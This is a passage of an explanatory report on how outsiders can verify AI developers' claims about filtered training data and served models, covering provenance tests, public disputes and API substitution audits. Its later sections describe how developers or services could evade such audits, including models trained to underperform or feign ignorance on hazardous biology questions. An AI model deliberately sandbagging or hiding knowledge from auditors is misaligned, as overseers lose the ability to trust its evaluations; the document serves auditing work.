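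The correlation is only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear over many texts. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of the more than 40 models fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. The test can also work through an API that returns only text, by estimating the probabilities from the model's answers.

One result comes close to refuting a filtering claim. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a collection without duplicates. The test strongly suggests (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers used the original collection instead. An outsider could discover this only because both collections were available in their training order.

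Most developers would refuse to publish all their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order in which the model trained on a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. This could distinguish Larch from an unfiltered sibling even if both began with the same random weights, as long as the two runs shuffled those articles differently. A developer planning a substitution could evade this test by keeping the articles in the same order in both runs.

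### Comparing answers with those of control models

An outsider who has neither the weights nor the training data can compare models by their answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspected parent and child the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token:

μ = matching tokens ÷ number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test needs control models that are known not to be the child's ancestors. It identifies a candidate as the parent only if the candidate agrees with the child significantly more than every control model does. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

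With 3,000 prompts per model, Nikolić and colleagues' test found the parent of 80 to 90% of derived models, and 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct. Choosing the prompts more carefully gave similar accuracy with 500 prompts. The researchers tested models with at most 4 billion parameters and didn't consider developers who try to hide a model's origin.

The test's precision (the share of named parents that were correct) depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for a collection of general models and below 10% for a more varied one. Using more prompts also lowered precision slightly, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to descent.

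Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. This is a particular problem for filtering because a filtered model and its unfiltered sibling may share more than 90% of their training documents. A tester who compares only answers could easily conclude that a model from the unfiltered run descends from the filtered model.

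### Public disputes over undisclosed parents

On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI questioned whether Huawei had developed its Pangu Pro MoE model independently of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measures how much attention weights vary within each layer and compares the patterns between models. According to Zhang (2025), the two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927, and Huawei's code still contained a Qwen copyright notice.

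Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025).

The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models reach 0.927. The paper covered 13 other models, nine of them from the Qwen series, which is a small sample for estimating that rate. The copyright notice shows that Huawei reused some code, but reusing code doesn't require reusing weights.

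Such a comparison can be badly misleading, as a dispute in South Korea shows. On January 1, 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government project to develop Korean models from scratch. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' layer normalization weights, which rescale values inside the model.

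Sionic AI's later reassessment, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original similarity as 0.99 and explains that these weights are mostly positive and close together in many models, which inflates the score. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although one rises and the other falls. The original figure therefore means little without a baseline from other pairs of models.

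Upstage had used some open-source code to make its model easier to run, and it corrected the license notice, Digital Today reports. The plagiarism dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*).

Another accusation in the same project concerned only the part of Naver's model that processes images. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that this part had a cosine similarity above 99.5% to Alibaba's equivalent and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%. The Pearson correlation is better evidence because it subtracts the average that misled Ko.

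### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Several tests are meant to catch companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. The auditor has a trusted copy of the advertised model, called the reference, and checks whether the service's answers could have come from it.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a company can evade simple checks for model substitution. Programs trained to recognize a model's style did no better than guessing when the substitute was an 8-bit version of the same model. Benchmark scores barely changed either, and a company can recognize well-known test questions and send them to the advertised model. A statistical comparison of answers worked for some larger models, but its detection rate fell to about the 5% false-alarm rate when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute.

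*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses ordinary questions, which are harder to recognize as a test. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model. The reference model scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are, and the auditor uses the scores to rank the service's answer among the reference answers. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank. The auditor rejects the service if the ranks depart from uniformity at the 5% significance level.

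Zhu, Ye and colleagues averaged the chance of detection over every possible share of diverted requests, from none to all. This average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit substitutes, depending on the model, and at most 13% for 8-bit substitutes. The test also detected fine-tuning on only 500 examples within the first pass over them. An auditor with a trusted copy of Larch might therefore notice if the developer served a version with extra training, at least if that training affected ordinary answers.

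Honest services also differ from one another. They may use different temperatures, discourage repetition, or add hidden instructions to the prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates such differences. The reference model gives each answer a score:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t under the model, Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. The auditor chooses the single temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A service fails if it has more of these than an honest service plausibly would. In the main tests, the limit was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers.

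Mei and colleagues required a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The highest rate for any of the 26 honest services was 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. These are some of the results for services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Answers | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
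| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same release, from an outside company | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same release, from its developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A version of Larch trained without filtering would probably be at least as hard to detect as the previous release of Qwen, since it would have the same size as Larch and nearly the same training text. Questions about virology should make the test more sensitive, because the filtered reference would assign low probability to correct technical answers. This advantage disappears if both models refuse such questions.

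A service can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that the second model imitates the style of the first, which reduced one classifier's detection rate from 97% to 72%. Tian's test, Lineup, has the claimed model continue the same conversation and compares the results. It had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four audited turns.

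All these comparisons need an authentic reference. For an open model, the auditor can download one. To check a company that resells a closed model, the auditor can use the original developer's service. But if the developer of a closed model is the suspect, no independent reference exists.

### Why descent doesn't establish filtering

Suppose an outsider has both the released Larch and the filtered checkpoint `71be`, and a reliable test for related weights. The result could be misleading in either direction:

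| How the released model came about | Related to `71be`? | Is the filtering claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of `71be` on filtered text | Yes | Yes |
| Further training of `71be` on virology papers | Yes | No |
| Unfiltered training from different random weights | No | No |
| Unfiltered training from the same random weights | Probably | No |
| Training from new random weights on filtered answers from `71be` | No | Possibly, but the declared origin is false |

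A reliable negative result can rule out the declared parent, and a positive result for another model can reveal an undeclared parent. Either would be enough to reject the developer's account. But a positive result for the declared parent can't confirm the filtering claim, because the version trained on virology papers passes too.

Better tests of descent wouldn't show whether a developer had restored the filtered knowledge. People who enforce licenses want a test that still recognizes a model after extensive further training. The test on Llemma did so after 750 billion tokens, more than 500 times the largest amount used to restore filtered knowledge in the retraining studies, so a developer could restore that knowledge without affecting the result.

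### Testing the model on the filtered subject

Tests of descent can't detect added knowledge, but an outsider can check for it by asking the model about the filtered subject. This requires no training records and covers everything that influenced the model, including undeclared data, teacher models and mistakes in the filter.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored 43% on hazardous biology and the filtered ones scored about 35%. About 400 questions would be enough to tell the unfiltered model from the filtered ones with a 5% risk of error in either direction. But outsiders rarely have filtered and unfiltered versions of a commercial model to compare, so they don't know what score to expect.

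A high score is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise. The model may have worked out answers from permitted science, become better at multiple-choice tests, used a search tool, or learned from documents that the filter missed.

A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have trained it to refuse, give wrong answers, or respond that it doesn't know. The service could also send hazardous questions to a weaker model. Refusals are visible, and a score far below the 25% expected from guessing would suggest that the model recognizes the right answers and avoids them. A developer who wanted to hide the knowledge could avoid both signs by training the model to score about as well as one trained on filtered data.

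If the weights are open, the auditor can run a stronger test by fine-tuning a copy on a limited amount of text about the subject and measuring how quickly its performance improves. A model usually recovers suppressed knowledge much faster than it learns new material. The auditor should test it on questions whose answers don't appear in the fine-tuning text, because otherwise the test would measure new learning. The test also requires suitable hazardous text, a secure place to work, and ideally a filtered model of similar size for comparison.

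Slow recovery would be good evidence that the knowledge is hard to restore, but not that the developer filtered the data, since unlearning followed by distillation can have a similar effect.
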